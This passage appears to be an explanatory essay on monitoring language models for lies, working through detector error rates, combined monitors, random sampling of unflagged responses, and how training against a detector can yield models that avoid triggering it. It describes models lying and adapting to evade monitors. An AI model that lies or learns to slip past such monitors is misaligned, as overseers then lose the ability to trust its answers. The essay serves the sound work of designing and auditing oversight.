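An imperfect lie detector may still be worth using because it takes little compute, covers every response, and may catch lies that other checks miss. A text monitor that catches half of all lies and a detector with a TPR of 80% would together catch 90% if they miss lies independently. If the text monitor catches only lies that the detector also flags, the total stays at 80%. Adding the text monitor also adds false alarms. In the example with 1,200 lies, if each monitor has an FPR of 1% and their errors are independent, the share of alarms that are right would fall from 45% with the detector alone to 31% with both, even though the two together would catch 90% of lies.

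OpenAI presents its monitoring as a second line of defence, behind training the model to behave well. It says that these safeguards "cannot replace good alignment of our models as capabilities increase".

The argument against using a lie detector as a monitor is that people will trust it when it raises no alarm. Suppose the detector in the first example catches only 9% of the model's lies, as one detector did with spontaneous lies on DolusChat. It raises 1,296 alarms, and reviewers confirm 108 of them. Now suppose the model is much more honest and tells only 135 lies, of which the detector catches 80%. It raises 1,307 alarms, and reviewers again confirm 108. The developer sees nearly the same numbers in both cases, but the detector missed 1,092 lies in the first case and 27 in the second.

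Checking a random sample of the responses that the detector did not flag would distinguish the two cases. A sample of 500 would probably contain about five lies if it came from the first model, and most likely none if it came from the second. The chance of finding none from the first model is about 1%. Checking 500 responses carefully takes little work compared with building the detector, and it guards against the most dangerous error, which is mistaking undetected lies for honesty. The check is less effective when lies are very rare, and it doesn't work at all if the reviewers lack the facts to recognize a lie.

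The checks should continue after each round of training, because a model can adapt to a detector that has influenced its training labels. This can happen unintentionally. OpenAI, for instance, says that monitoring shows it where to improve its models' alignment. That is a sensible use of alarms, but if developers repeatedly change the training until the alarms stop, they select for models that do not trigger the monitor, and the alarm count becomes weaker evidence of honesty.

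The harm from a false alarm depends on the action it triggers. When 45% of alarms are correct, having a person review the response is clearly worthwhile, but automatically punishing the model or blocking the answer would be wrong more often than right. OpenAI's rule that staff pause an activity unless they can rule out a false alarm is strict, but a breach of a security boundary leaves records that investigators can check within half an hour. There is often no such record for a suspected lie, so a developer who applied the same rule to lies might have to choose between pausing frequently and ignoring the monitor.
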